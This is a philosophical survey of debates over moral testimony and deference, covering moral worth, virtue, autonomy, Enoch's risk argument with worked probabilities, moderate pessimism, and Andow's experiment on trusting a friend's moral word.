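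Markovits could reply that both actions have moral worth and that the adviser is better in some other way. Her account of moral worth allows this reply, because she says in *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains* (2012) that it captures only one important sense of moral goodness.

The doctor example has a different weakness, because the patient relies on the doctor for a medical fact. He knows he is taking the medicine to get better, and her word is evidence that it will help. If a friend tells Eleanor only that eating meat is wrong, she learns that there is some reason to avoid it but not what the reason is. Markovits's argument is therefore more convincing about Sam, who knows that the child's life is at stake, than about a listener who has no idea what the reason for the verdict is.

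Even David Enoch, an optimist about moral testimony, thinks something is missing when a person acts on a judgment formed by deferring. Hlobil, in *Why You Cannot Make People Better by Telling them What is Good*, quotes him as calling this "much less of a moral achievement" than reaching the true judgment without deference, because it isn't the appropriate response to the morally relevant features of the case. Hlobil thinks this explanation is on the right track, but he also thinks people often ought to act on trustworthy moral testimony.

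### Sam with and without the phone

Sliwa argues that even if Hills is right about the rescue, Sam can earn credit for phoning his friend for advice. He doesn't know what to do, reasonably believes his friend is more likely to get the right answer, and asks because he wants to get it right. Asking is the right thing to do, he does it for the right reasons, and he understands why it is right, so it meets Hills's own standard. Sliwa thinks Sam would be even more blameworthy if he avoided asking to give the rescue more moral worth than if he simply failed to ask.

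This applies only to people who ask because they want to act rightly. Another of Sliwa's characters deserves no credit for asking, because she always consults her mother about hard moral decisions so that she can blame her mother for her own wrong choices.

Sliwa also argues that testimony isn't what prevents the rescue from having full moral worth. She compares the Sam who phones with one who doesn't. The second Sam knows that his friend is more likely to get the right answer, but he relies on his own judgment and happens to conclude, correctly, that he should save the child. Sliwa doubts that he deserves praise for the rescue, because he took a risk in deciding alone. Even if he does, he also deserves blame for not phoning. If the rescue lacks full moral worth in both versions, the reason is that, before he thought of phoning, Sam didn't know something he should have known.

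If the Sam who decides alone simply guesses, for example by tossing a coin, he does worse than the Sam who phones. He neither knows that he should save the child nor understands why, and the same method could easily have led him to walk away.

But suppose he thinks it over and realizes that a ruined suit is trivial beside a child's death. He is no longer ignorant when he jumps in, and he acts for the reason that makes the rescue right. He may deserve blame for gambling on his own judgment instead of phoning, but that doesn't make the rescue itself less worthy. Hills can reasonably say that this rescue has more moral worth than one done purely on his friend's word.

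This still doesn't give Sam a reason not to phone. He can't know in advance that he will think well. Phoning reduces the moral worth of his action only if he would otherwise have seen the reasons himself and doesn't look for them after hearing the answer.

### How much does the agent's credit matter?

Sliwa finds it odd to worry about the credit at all. Suppose a woman sees the child drowning but isn't a confident swimmer, so she calls to a friend to jump in. It would be strange to ask whether she got full moral credit for the rescue. It matters most that someone saves the child, and people with limited moral judgment may have to ask for help just as poor swimmers do.

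Hills's own account of moral worth makes it hard for her to disagree. A worthy agent acts for the reasons that make her action right, and these don't include the credit she will get for it. If Sam keeps his phone in his pocket because he wants the rescue to be entirely his achievement, he is putting his moral record ahead of the child's life. Even if he then does the right thing, that motive adds nothing to its moral worth. Moral worth can help explain why acting on someone's word seems second best, but it is a poor reason for refusing to take it.

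The people an action affects usually have no stake in whether the agent gets credit for it. All three shopkeepers give their customers the right change, but the customers also care how reliably each man will stay honest. The one who acts from self-interest may cheat them when he can get away with it, and the one who takes someone's word for what is right may cheat them if he finds a worse adviser. Similarly, the child in the lake could drown while Sam waits for his friend to answer, and next time Sam may not have a phone. Giving Sam full credit for this rescue would not reduce those dangers, because they come from his inability to see for himself that a child matters more than a suit.

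## Does moral deference harm character or autonomy?

An adult should be able to see that a child matters more than a suit. If Sam can't, that is a fault in Sam, whatever we think of his rescue or the belief behind it. Howell also looks for the problem with moral deference in the person's character. He accepts that people can learn moral truths from others and act rightly on them, even for the right reasons. A girl whose priest taught her that lying is wrong may tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. But he thinks her character may still lack something.

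He reaches this view partly by imagining four people, whose cases suggest that people who defer don't simply lack understanding. One has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and the other attacking it. He can explain what either side would say about any case, but he can't decide which is right, so he asks Google Morals. The app answers "utilitarianism", and he concludes that he should take a healthy man's organs to save five other people. Another, Urkel, has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so no case strikes him as wrong. He gets his basic judgments from the app, such as that causing needless pain is bad, and works out the rest flawlessly. If the app is right, both men understand their conclusions by Hills's standard, but something is wrong with each of them.

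In one example, Alastair has strong moral intuitions and a theory he can defend against anyone, but a subtle mistake makes some of his conclusions false. He therefore can't understand why they are true, but he doesn't share the fault of people who defer. In another, Ursula is bad at moral explanations and leaves them to others, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, which Howell finds admirable.

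Urkel is the most persuasive of the four. A defender of Hills could say that Urkel doesn't understand his basic judgments, but few people can explain why needless suffering is bad. Most of us just see that it is. Urkel differs from us mainly in having no reaction of his own to suffering.

### Howell's argument from virtue

Howell's view of virtue is roughly Aristotle's. He quotes the philosopher Julia Annas, who points out that Jane can do something generous, or feel generous, without being a generous person. If she is generous, she reliably gives when she should, feels good about it, and has intuitions and beliefs about when to give. These also strengthen one another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

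1. A person fully has a virtue only if her beliefs, feelings, intuitions and motives fit together in this way.
2. A deferred belief rests on someone else's belief. It doesn't come from the listener's own feelings, intuitions and reasons, and there is no guarantee that it will produce them.
3. So while she holds the belief only by deference, it stands apart from the rest of her character.
4. Other things being equal, she is therefore further from full virtue than if she had reached the same belief in another way.

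Someone who defers on a moral question may have a gap in their character before they ask. Someone who doesn't know the way from New York to Boston merely lacks information, but someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad presumably doesn't feel what most people feel when they see it. Being told the answer may not change this. They could learn that they should give a lot of their money to the needy and still not want to, or resent every payment.

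Other problems take longer to appear. Someone who defers may be as unsure about new cases as Eleanor was about leather and mussels, and he may not notice that the only good reasons for his new belief count against some of his old beliefs. Howell adds that such a person's praise and blame will seem random to others, who will find it hard to trust him.

This account explains why it seems worse to take a new value from someone than to let a priest weigh the values one already has, because the priest's verdict at least suits the listener's existing feelings. It also explains the case of the amnesiac who readopts his old view of abortion, which once fitted his character but may not fit it now.

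One objection draws on Kant's example of a man so numbed by grief that he feels nothing for people in need but helps them anyway, out of duty. Kant thought this man's action had genuine moral worth. Howell can agree, because he is assessing the man rather than the action, and he claims only that the numbness is a shortcoming.

Hills accepts that full virtue probably requires this kind of integration but doubts that deference is especially to blame when it is missing. A person who "just sees" that helping the needy is right may not care much about it. She may also just see that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else she believes. But someone who hears from a friend that she should help the needy may find that this fits everything she already thinks, and start giving. Even if it doesn't fit at first, she could begin by trusting a reliable person and integrate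 the belief later.

Howell can accept the point about timing because, by his definition, a belief is no longer deferred once it rests on the listener's own reasons and feelings. But this makes it nearly true by definition that deferred beliefs are isolated, and he draws the stronger conclusion that deference can have a "crippling effect" on character. That causal claim needs evidence, as does the suggestion that people stop looking for reasons once they have an answer.

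Roger Crisp also uses virtue to explain the drawback of deference. Knutzen groups him with Hills, Howell and Callahan, who treat appreciating the reasons behind a moral judgment as a crucial part of virtue. This version emphasizes understanding more, so Ursula's case is a bigger problem for it.

### Believing without feeling

Hills's comparison with intuition shows that other moral beliefs can also be isolated, but not that they are isolated as often. Someone who intuits that an act is cruel has usually noticed something about it, whereas being told only the verdict gives her nothing to react to. Fletcher bases his explanation on this difference.

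Fletcher compares two remarks: "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me" and "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me." The second sounds like a joke, or a roundabout way of reporting Ruth's opinion. Fletcher doubts that this is because people worry about their moral understanding or the moral worth of their actions, since few people have thought about either. He thinks the problem is that feelings are difficult to acquire on someone's word. Anger, blame and guilt respond to features of what a person did. Someone who hears only that a friend's cousin did something immoral can believe it but has nothing in particular to be angry about.

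When the listener does know the details, her existing feelings hinder new ones. Suppose a woman has thought carefully about the death penalty and finds it acceptable, then takes a friend's word that it is wrong. She has learned nothing new about executions, so she probably won't start to feel angry at the people who carry them out. Similarly, a food critic's assurance that a dish is delicious won't stop a diner from finding it disgusting.

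How much this matters depends on what moral judgments are. If they are feelings, it is hard to see how anyone could defer about them. If they combine a belief with a feeling, the listener can easily acquire the belief without the feeling. Fletcher also considers a view open to moral realists, on which judging an act wrong means believing that a feeling such as resentment would be fitting. The listener then believes that resentment is fitting but doesn't feel it, so her belief and her feelings conflict. Realists who see no close connection between moral judgments and feelings can't use this explanation.

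The explanation fits Eleanor, who probably still likes steak. But people can also end up in her position by thinking for themselves, like the person Fletcher mentions who convinces himself that eating meat is wrong but can't bring himself to blame people who do it. The explanation is also weak when the listener already has the relevant feelings. Anna, the journalist, cares about honesty and dreads worrying her parents. If a friend tells her to be honest with them, the advice supports one of two feelings she already has. This may be why few people mind when friends help each other weigh considerations they can both see.

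On Fletcher's account, deferring to others should seem odd wherever judgments are closely tied to feelings, not just in morality. He thinks it does, as with judgments about what is beautiful, shameful, disgusting or lovable. It doesn't seem odd to take someone's word that *soñoliento* is Spanish for "sleepy".

### Troubling cases outside morality

Optimists go further and argue that the moral subject matter isn't what makes deference troubling. Sliwa points out that it would be just as troubling if an adult had to ask whether gender makes a difference to intelligence, or whether "some Xs are F" implies "all Xs are F". Groll and Decker add the example of a surgeon who relies on someone else to tell her how to perform an operation. The people in these examples should already know what they are asking, and perhaps the same is true of Sam. Deference outside morality can also be troubling when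 the question is controversial or the adviser knows no more than the listener.

Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, examines six explanations of this kind, based on controversy, the listener's ignorance, the adviser being only a peer, luck in choosing an adviser, the lack of an independent check, and a shortage of moral experts. He argues that even together they don't explain every troubling moral case.

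Lewis sets Sam aside because it is already bizarre that Sam has to ask, whether or not he believes the answer, and pessimists are interested in people with ordinary moral competence. Lewis also argues against the view that deference is troubling because moral questions are controversial. He lists practices that he suspects the vast majority of moral philosophers would consider permissible in normal circumstances, including gambling and divorcing someone because one has fallen out of love. He thinks it would still be troubling to believe this purely on the philosophers' word. But it isn't troubling if a man reads a book containing a sound argument that eating meat is wrong, follows the argument and believes the conclusion, although the question is still controversial.

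To test the explanation from peers, Lewis imagines ten equally good judges who have thought about a moral question independently, nine of whom disagree with the tenth. Together, the nine are not his peers, because they are more likely to be right than he is. If each judge is right 60% of the time, for instance, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds are (0.6/0.4)⁸, or about 26 to 1, that the nine are right. Lewis thinks it would still be off-putting if the tenth simply adopted their view.

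Lewis's most detailed case is about Andy, who wants to know whether euthanasia is permissible. A moral philosopher has given him many verdicts in the past, and each time he investigated the question himself and eventually agreed with her. This time he just believes her when she says that euthanasia is generally permissible. He has good evidence that she is reliable. Lewis thinks Andy gains knowledge but still finds the deference troubling.

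An optimist can reply that euthanasia is controversial, so controversy could explain the unease about Andy even if luck can't. This reply doesn't work for the gambling example, since Lewis assumes that moral philosophers agree about gambling. But it is also less obvious that anything is wrong in that example. An optimist might feel no unease about someone who has never thought about gambling and believes it is permissible because nearly everyone who has studied the question thinks so. Lewis's cases make it unlikely that any one of the six explanations is sufficient. Whether some combination of them is sufficient depends on how many people share his reactions.

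Lewis also clarifies what pessimists object to. People often say that Anna does nothing odd when she asks a friend what to tell her family. Lewis replies that she may be treating the friend's opinion as one piece of evidence among others, or acting on it without making up her mind. In his revised version, Anna firmly believes, solely because her friend said so, that she should tell her family, and she will keep believing it until she has a reason to stop. He finds this version as troubling as Eleanor's case.

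### Autonomy and independence of mind

If Andy isn't ignorant, careless or lucky, perhaps the trouble is that he isn't thinking for himself. Philosophers often attribute this autonomy explanation to Driver's *Autonomy and the Asymmetry Problem for Moral Expertise* (2006), though Howell associates the paper with the difficulty of telling whether a moral adviser is trustworthy. A related explanation appeals to authenticity, the idea that a person's moral beliefs should express who she really is.

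Howell doubts that deference takes away anyone's autonomy. A person can freely decide to ask, and once she has the answer she is free to act rightly or wrongly. She depends on her adviser, but everyone's actions depend on many outside factors, and nobody would be autonomous if that were enough to destroy autonomy.

Howell's own example of Gary makes this harder to accept. Gary has moral intuitions but doesn't trust them. He lacks the patience for moral theory and fears that studying it might make him like Alastair, sophisticated and wrong. So he takes every moral question to Google Morals and follows its answers. We might compare him to a surgeon who operates with a textbook open beside the patient, and say that he isn't doing his job as a moral agent. Gary could answer that he never agreed to take on that job and is just making sure he acts correctly. Howell concludes that Gary has one important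 virtue, since he wants true moral beliefs and is good at getting them, but that his generous actions don't come from generosity, or his honest ones from honesty.

This is true, but it leaves out how much power Gary gives to whoever runs the app. If its answers about honesty changed overnight, he would change too, without resisting. Howell is right that a single free decision to defer leaves a person's autonomy intact, but a policy of always deferring does not, even if she adopted it freely.

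Knutzen finds an ideal of independence in the way adults teach children. When Johnny hits Suzy, adults tell him to stop, but they also ask how he would feel if she hit him. A parent may be disappointed when a child has merely picked up a correct moral view at school. If the child has reasoned her way to a mistaken view, the parent may worry about the mistake but not about her independence.

This ideal doesn't yet explain what is wrong with deference, because we still need to know why independence matters. Knutzen raises a similar objection to accounts based on virtue. Cheating is unfair, and that is why Kant's shopkeeper shouldn't cheat his customers. Responding to that unfairness is virtuous, but his virtue isn't what makes cheating wrong. Likewise, if a person sometimes ought to defer, a virtuous person will defer on those occasions, so we can't find out when to defer by asking what is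 virtuous. This is a good objection to using virtue as a guide to when people should defer. It is weaker against Howell, who allows that people should often defer and says only that those who need to are less than ideal.

Knutzen proposes several values that could support the ideal, including being able to justify oneself to others. Tammy holds her view about eating meat because a thoughtful friend told her it was correct. When someone challenges her, she can probably come up with considerations about animals, but they aren't why she holds the view, so an honest answer would be about her friend.

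Another value is taking part in morality as an insider. Knutzen imagines a society in which everyone has to hop on one foot at bus stops and people shun anyone who doesn't, though nobody knows the reason for the rule. Like the hopping rule, moral rules apply to everyone, and people who break them can face severe blame. It would be better if people who live under such rules could see their point.

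Deference may also weaken moral reasoning. Knutzen argues that taking someone's word gives a person a new moral belief without showing how it connects to their other moral beliefs, so it gives little help with unfamiliar cases. He cites psychological research in which people were more likely to discover general patterns when they looked for explanations. He adds that a society needs people who think for themselves to correct its moral mistakes.

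Knutzen prefers these values to moral understanding partly because they depend less on success. A person who thinks hard about torture may never understand why it is wrong, or whether it always is, but the effort can still improve her reasoning and give her something of her own to say. If only understanding mattered, people with little education would have less reason to think for themselves than philosophers do, which he finds implausible.

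### One act and a settled habit

Knutzen points out that keeping a moral belief on someone's word is generally worse than forming one that way, which helps show where these arguments apply. He adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a student can't follow his professor's argument but accepts its moral conclusion on the professor's authority. In one version, the student thinks about it later and begins to see the professor's reasons. In the other, he thinks no further and years later still believes it only because the professor said so. The second student seems much worse, though both began in the same way. How a moral belief starts hardly matters by itself, since someone might wake in the night convinced for no reason that eating meat is wrong, and then find good reasons for it.

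Knutzen allows for exceptions, since moral reflection takes time that people could sometimes spend on something morally more important. He adds that postponing reflection may be a mistake for people who will predictably be worse at deliberating later in life.

Keeping one belief for years also differs from habitually deferring. The second student may think for himself about everything else, as Andy usually does, whereas Gary never thinks for himself. Some of the arguments apply to all of them and others only to Gary.

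Howell infers that someone who has to ask a moral question lacks the right feelings. This inference can apply to a single question, but only a very basic one, such as whether suffering is bad. It doesn't work for whether Anna should tell her parents about a dangerous trip. The clash between belief and feeling that Fletcher describes can also arise the first time someone defers, and it lasts until her feelings match her belief. Tammy has difficulty justifying herself for as long as she has no reasons of her own, but this affects only what she says about meat.

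The arguments about reasoning skill and coherence apply only to people who hold many moral beliefs by deference. One such belief among hundreds will hardly make a person unpredictable or leave her unable to handle new cases. Lewis notes that Hills, too, is concerned with continual deference when she worries about people failing to develop their moral judgment. The case against Gary is therefore much stronger than the case against Eleanor. The argument about skill is also weaker if a person defers on only one kind of moral question. The host in Sreenivasan's example could ask Gina every time he is unsure what generosity requires and still get plenty of practice at judging what is honest or fair.

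In *The Non-remedial Value of Dependence on Moral Testimony* (2018), McShane argues that relying on others' moral testimony can be part of an ideal moral life. Defenders of moral deference usually present it as a remedy for some defect, such as bias or inexperience, which suggests that better people would need it less. According to Knutzen, defenders of views like McShane's claim that relying on moral testimony can build trust in intimate relationships and empower people whom others have unjustly refused to believe.

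Suppose a woman tells her husband that he was unkind to her mother at dinner. He has gone over the conversation and can't see it, but he believes her. If he accepted only the criticisms he could confirm for himself, he would be treating her as a witness to cross-examine, and their marriage would probably be worse. Howell could say that a more perceptive man wouldn't have needed to be told, but even two very perceptive people will sometimes notice different things, so they would still need this kind of trust.

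The example supports a husband trusting his wife, whom he knows well and who would be hurt if he didn't believe her. It gives Gary no similar reason to trust an app. It also gives the husband no reason to stop thinking about the dinner, since he can take his wife's word that he was unkind and keep trying to see what she saw.

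## When is it right, or even required, to defer?

Few people would criticise a husband for taking his wife's word that he was unkind at dinner. Sliwa builds her main argument on everyday cases like this. There is usually nothing wrong with asking for moral advice and taking it, and taking moral advice is one way of relying on moral testimony. So there isn't always something wrong with relying on moral testimony.

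Sliwa's examples include the engaged couple, who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the wealthier parents for more money, and Susan, who wonders whether her friends are bullying the new girl. Sliwa agrees that some requests for advice are really requests for facts, such as whether the parents would be upset. But the couple could know that the parents would happily pay and still not know whether it is reasonable to ask them.

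They may also have good reason to trust a friend's answer over their own. Bias is hard to correct, even for someone who has noticed it. If Susan tried to allow for her loyalty, she might overcompensate and treat harmless jokes as bullying. A friend may also have had more practice at making the relevant distinction. For example, someone with many siblings may be more sensitive to unfairness than an only child. Doctors ask colleagues for help for the same reasons. A doctor looking at a friend's X-ray may hope too strongly that the friend is healthy, or may have seen too few X-rays of that kind.

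### Is taking advice the same as deferring?

Hills would reply that these people are using their friends' answers to guide their own reflection, not deferring. Sliwa's objection to this distinction applies especially well here, because people often ask for advice so that they can stop deliberating. On her view, moral advice is moral testimony about what to do.

Lewis replies for the pessimists, as he does about Anna, that the couple may be treating their friend's opinion only as evidence. If they do defer because they have to decide what to do, a pessimist can accept that the urgency or importance of the decision may outweigh the reason not to defer.

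Someone might instead defer about how the moral considerations weigh against each other. Lewis gives the example of Eric, who agrees with a friend that the death penalty deters some murderers and sometimes kills innocent people. He defers to her only about which of these matters more. Lewis finds this as troubling as his own revised version of Anna's case if Eric believes her firmly and keeps believing her.

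Lewis challenges critics to find a case of moral deference that isn't troubling and in which nothing defeats the reason against deferring. Such a case would be hard to find, because he lets so many things defeat that reason, including time pressure, high stakes, bias and even uncertainty about what to do. Nearly everyone who sincerely asks for advice is uncertain. But Lewis lets an uncertain person act on advice without fully believing it, so he and Sliwa agree that the couple can do what their friend says. They disagree only about whether the couple should also believe her outright.

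### What goes wrong in the troubling cases

Sliwa still has to explain why Sam and Eleanor seem odd. Sam's problem is his ignorance, not the phone call that cures it.

A factual question can seem just as odd because of the ignorance behind it. Sliwa imagines Mark, a sexist who believes that women are less intelligent than men. The clever women in his college classes make him slightly less confident of this, so he asks a male friend. The friend says that women aren't less intelligent, and Mark believes him. The problem is that Mark had to ask, and nobody would conclude from his case that there is something wrong with factual testimony.

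Eleanor's question is hard enough to excuse her for not knowing the answer, but it is as controversial as the disputed Monet, so one friend's answer can't settle it. Sliwa says the same about someone who becomes a consequentialist, judging actions only by their results, because a friend told her the theory is true.

Bad motives can also make deference look wrong. In another version of the story, Eleanor is a self-conscious teenager who is terrified of standing out. She wants to know what her friends think about eating meat, not whether eating it is wrong. In a parallel non-moral case, John fears displeasing his laboratory supervisor, so he leaves all the interpretation of the data to his lab partner and blames his partner for any mistakes.

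Sliwa's last case is Maria, who has no confidence in herself and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa thinks Maria has given up as an agent, and that it would be equally troubling if her husband decided what she wore and ate.

These explanations fit the people Sliwa describes, but they don't obviously fit Gary, who takes every moral question to Google Morals. He isn't trying to avoid blame, and he sincerely wants true moral beliefs. He would probably still seem odd if the app answered only questions that were neither obvious nor controversial. Maria is the closest parallel, since Gary has also stopped deciding for himself. But the explanation of her case counts against Gary's habit of deferring, and Hills and Howell could largely agree with it.

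### Peter and the housing cooperative

Karen Jones's example of Peter shows what a person can lose by insisting on seeing the reasons for himself. As Wiland (1999) retells it, Peter had lived in a cooperative house for two years. New members needed unanimous approval, and several times some of the residents rejected men they considered sexist. Peter often couldn't see what these men had done wrong. He thought it would be irresponsible simply to trust the other residents' judgment, so he came to regard the decisions as unjust and moved out.

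Jones thinks that believing the women would have allowed Peter "to borrow moral knowledge". He had good reason to believe them, since he sometimes failed to see sexism even after someone explained it to him.

Wiland doubts that Peter would have been accepting a moral claim on someone else's word. Peter already believed that treating people differently because of their sex is generally unjustified. Perhaps he needed to learn only the non-moral fact that a particular man had done this, and could then have applied his own principle.

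Jones (1999) replies that almost all our norms for dealing with one another depend on gender. If so, Peter would learn very little from hearing that a man treated women differently, because nearly everyone does so in some way. He needed to know which differences were unjustified, and that is a moral question. Jones's reply seems right, and it explains why Peter found subtle cases difficult.

Wiland also argues that moral trust is better understood as trust in advice, because advice concerns what to do. Peter could have believed that the men were sexist and still moved out, for example because he preferred to live in a house that decided by majority vote. Jones answers that Peter left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions, and he wouldn't have thought the decisions unjust if he had believed the women. She treats advice as a kind of testimony, as Sliwa later did, but one that is mostly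 suited to people who are close, because an adviser usually has to know a lot about the other person's life and values. Other moral testimony can come from someone less close, since even a near stranger could tell Peter that a remark was sexist.

People who live or work together also need some of this trust to decide anything. Jones and Schroeter warn that people who trust themselves too much and refuse even limited deference put joint deliberation at risk. In Peter's house, a member who accepted only the objections he could see for himself would in effect be asking everyone else to limit their decisions to what he could perceive. If he was wrong, the women would also have suffered much of the harm, since they would have had to live with the men.

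### Enoch's argument from risk

This kind of risk to other people is central to David Enoch's argument that people are sometimes obliged to defer. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If someone else is a better judge, that duty can require them to defer, and Enoch thinks doing so may even be admirable.

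Enoch's main example, which Dowding quotes at length, has a narrator who lives in Israel. Whenever a war breaks out, the narrator at first thinks it justified, and within a couple of weeks he is ashamed of having thought so. From the first day, his colleague Alon makes the criticisms that the narrator comes to only later. Now another war begins. The narrator studies the facts and concludes that his country is largely in the right, but Alon says that the war is wrong. Alon knows no non-moral facts that the narrator doesn't. The narrator has to cast the deciding vote on funding the war, and Enoch thinks he should believe Alon and vote against it, because otherwise he would needlessly increase the risk that other people are wronged.

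The argument depends on how confident the narrator can be that Alon is the better judge. Suppose, as an illustration, that the narrator is right about 70% of such questions. A true expert would be right about 90%, and a false expert, who only seems to have good judgment, about 50%. If *p* is the probability that Alon is a true expert, the probability that he is right is

0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*.

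If the narrator defers, the probability of being right is greater than 0.7 only if *p* is greater than one half. If *p* is 0.8, deferring reduces the narrator's risk of being wrong from 30% to 18%. If *p* is 0.3, it increases the risk to 38%.

For this test, the narrator should use his value of *p* from before he heard Alon's answer. If their mistakes are independent, a true expert would disagree with him 34% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, so the disagreement is some evidence that Alon isn't an expert. But the calculation already includes that evidence. If *p* starts at 0.55, the disagreement lowers it to about 0.45, yet Alon is still slightly more likely to be right than the narrator, at about 52%. If the narrator lowered *p* first and then checked whether it was above one half, he would count the disagreement twice and trust himself too much.

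### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, the calculation treats both possible mistakes as equally bad. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes the alternative, moral hedging, in which a person unsure which moral theory is true considers both how likely each theory is to be true and how strong its reasons are. The narrator can hedge in a similar way.

Suppose that funding an unjust war is twice as bad as refusing to fund a just one, and that before either man judges the war it is equally likely to be just or unjust. The two men can disagree in two ways, with these probabilities:

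- Alon is right and the narrator is wrong: 0.27*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)
- The narrator is right and Alon is wrong: 0.07*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

If Alon calls the war unjust and the narrator thinks it just, the narrator should vote against it when twice the first probability is greater than the second, which happens when *p* is above about 0.10. If their views are reversed, the narrator should vote to fund the war only when the first probability is greater than twice the second, which requires *p* to be above about 0.81. Alon therefore needs much better credentials to persuade the narrator to support a war than to oppose one.

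These results support deferring in action more than in belief. If *p* is 0.3 and Alon calls the war unjust, the probability that he is right is only about 41%. The narrator should still vote against the war, but he shouldn't believe that it is unjust. The argument also gives him little reason to defer about questions that won't affect what anyone does, such as whether some ancient war was just.

Hedging can also give too much power to strict advisers. A listener who obeys every warning that might be right and requires little sacrifice may end up obeying the strictest people she knows, even if none of them is a particularly good judge. She can partly avoid this by considering the burden each restriction places on her and on other people, and by remembering that forbidding too much can also be a moral mistake.

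### Is the narrator deferring to Alon's moral judgment?

Dowding agrees that the narrator should vote against the war but denies that Alon has any authority about what is right. Alon has a good record only in the sense that the narrator later came to agree with him. Dowding concludes that the narrator is relying on Alon just to predict the narrator's own considered judgment, and that Alon's advantage is that he stays calm when other people are swept up in nationalist feeling.

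But staying calm is one way of being a better moral judge, and it is the advantage at issue in Sliwa's cases of bias. And even if the listener's own later judgments are used as the test, that does not show that she is deferring only about those judgments. People learn to trust a weather forecaster by looking outside the next day, but they trust the forecaster about the weather, not about what they will later believe about it.

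Dowding's objection does show that the record is only as good as the narrator's later judgments. Enoch also says that critical views become easier to voice and hear in Israel as a war goes on. The narrator admits that he tends to go along with prevailing opinion at the start of a war, so he may be doing the same two weeks later. Alon's record would be stronger if the narrator still agreed with him years later, or if people outside the country had reached the same conclusions.

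### Why required deference can still seem suspect

Although Enoch is an optimist, he agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and he doesn't try to explain this away as a mistake. He thinks it seems fishy because of the emotions that often accompany moral judgments. These emotions are usually directed at what makes an action right or wrong, not at its rightness or wrongness as such. If the narrator votes against the war only because Alon called it wrong, he evidently wants to avoid wrongdoing, but the vote needn't express any horror at what the war will do to people.

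According to Enoch, people are uneasy about all opaque evidence in morality, not just testimony. He seems to call evidence opaque when it indicates that something is wrong without revealing why. Howell's imaginary brain scanner would be an example, since it could show a user that a wise person disapproves of the war without showing the reason. Enoch adds that the unease extends to other questions about values and norms. His explanation resembles Fletcher's, and it is easier to combine with pessimism than Sliwa's because it implies that someone who defers may really lack something.

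### The middle position

Knutzen calls Enoch's argument from risk "especially compelling", but thinks it can't be right that people must almost always defer when doing so would make their moral beliefs more accurate. He and Lewis both defend moderate pessimism, which Lewis (2020) defines in *Moral Deference, Moral Assertion, and Pragmatics* as the view that people have a reason to avoid moral deference, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

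Knutzen explains how a person can be right to defer and still have something to regret. Someone who justifiably harms another person may still owe an apology, and someone who makes the better of two choices may still regret missing what the other offered. The second comparison fits deference better, because the narrator doesn't owe anyone an apology for listening to Alon. But he has voted on a war without seeing for himself what was wrong with it, and it would have been better if he had. Lewis adds that a person who has only deferred doesn't meet plausible standards for asserting moral claims. On this view, the narrator can vote against the war and report Alon's opinion, but he isn't in a good position to tell others on his own authority that the war is wrong.

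Sreenivasan agrees that it is better not to need to defer, but he denies that this is an objection to deferring. Suppose the host who asked Gina about his cousin's hotel can't see why her answer is right. He can believe her, guess or do nothing, and none of these will give him moral understanding. So the value of understanding gives him no reason against believing her, not even one outweighed by his need for an answer. If working out the answer himself were possible and his best option, he would be wrong not to do it. But he would be just as wrong if he guessed, so Sreenivasan thinks that even then the fault isn't in deferring.

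This argument works when the host has to decide at once, but he may later understand what he can't now. By the time another relative asks to stay, he may have noticed what Gina noticed about the first visit. Moderate pessimists can say that he was right to believe her and still has a reason to keep thinking. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) likewise points out that accepting someone's testimony can be part of a continuing moral inquiry.

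Knutzen's own rule is stricter in that a person should defer only when the question is urgent enough, and should otherwise suspend judgment and think further. That may suit someone wondering about the ethics of a technology that doesn't exist yet, but it is harder to apply to Eleanor, who has to decide what to eat tonight. If she eats meat while she thinks it over, she risks doing wrong. She could stop eating it in the meantime, which would avoid that risk without requiring her to believe her friend.

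### Where the two sides agree

Optimists and moderate pessimists can both accept deference when the listener wants to do the right thing and has good reason to think that the adviser is the better judge of this particular question. Pessimists usually also want at least one of these conditions to hold:

- The listener's own judgment is biased, clouded by emotion or not yet fully developed.
- She has to act before she could work out the answer.
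- A mistake could seriously wrong other people.
- She has tried to understand the reasons and can't, or the effort would take her away from something morally more important.

Susan and the narrator clearly meet the first of these conditions, and so does Peter if his trouble recognizing sexism counts as undeveloped judgment. When a listener meets several of the conditions, refusing to defer can be reckless. Pessimists would still want her to look for the reasons afterwards if she can, and Sliwa can welcome this too, since she thinks taking advice can help people get better at making moral distinctions themselves.

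The two sides still disagree about a competent adult who has time to think, faces no great risk of wronging anyone, and would simply rather ask someone who knows. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with this if the adviser is reliable and the question isn't controversial. Knutzen would say the person should try to work it out first.

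## How do people judge and respond to moral testimony in experiments?

Philosophers on both sides rely partly on their reactions to cases like Eleanor's, and Lewis's defence of pessimism depends on how many people share his reactions. Experiments can show whether people outside philosophy react the same way, and whether people who disapprove of moral deference avoid it when they get moral advice themselves.

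### Can a friend's word give someone moral knowledge?

Andow (2019), in *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, describes the first experiment on whether people treat moral testimony differently from factual testimony. The 301 participants, recruited online, each answered questions about one topic: whether a painting is large, whether a painting is beautiful, or whether an action is immoral. They imagined basing an opinion solely on a friend's word, or solely on first-hand experience. They then rated whether this would be legitimate and whether they would know the answer. The scale ran from −100 (completely illegitimate, or definitely don't know) to 100. The average ratings were:

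| Opinion | Legitimate: first-hand | Legitimate: friend's word | Knowledge: first-hand | Knowledge: friend's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painting is large | 47 | −1 | 46 | 47 |
| An action is immoral | 31 | −32 | 37 | −22 |
| A painting is beautiful | 56 | −48 | 53 | −38 |

The knowledge ratings fit the asymmetry thesis well. Relying on a friend instead of first-hand experience lowered the average rating by 59 points when the question was about morality but made no difference when it was about size. The legitimacy ratings fit less well, because people also had doubts about relying solely on a friend to judge a painting's size. Legitimacy fell by 63 points for morality and 48 for size, and the difference was not statistically significant. Testimony about beauty did worst, which supports Fletcher's view that the oddity isn't confined to morality.

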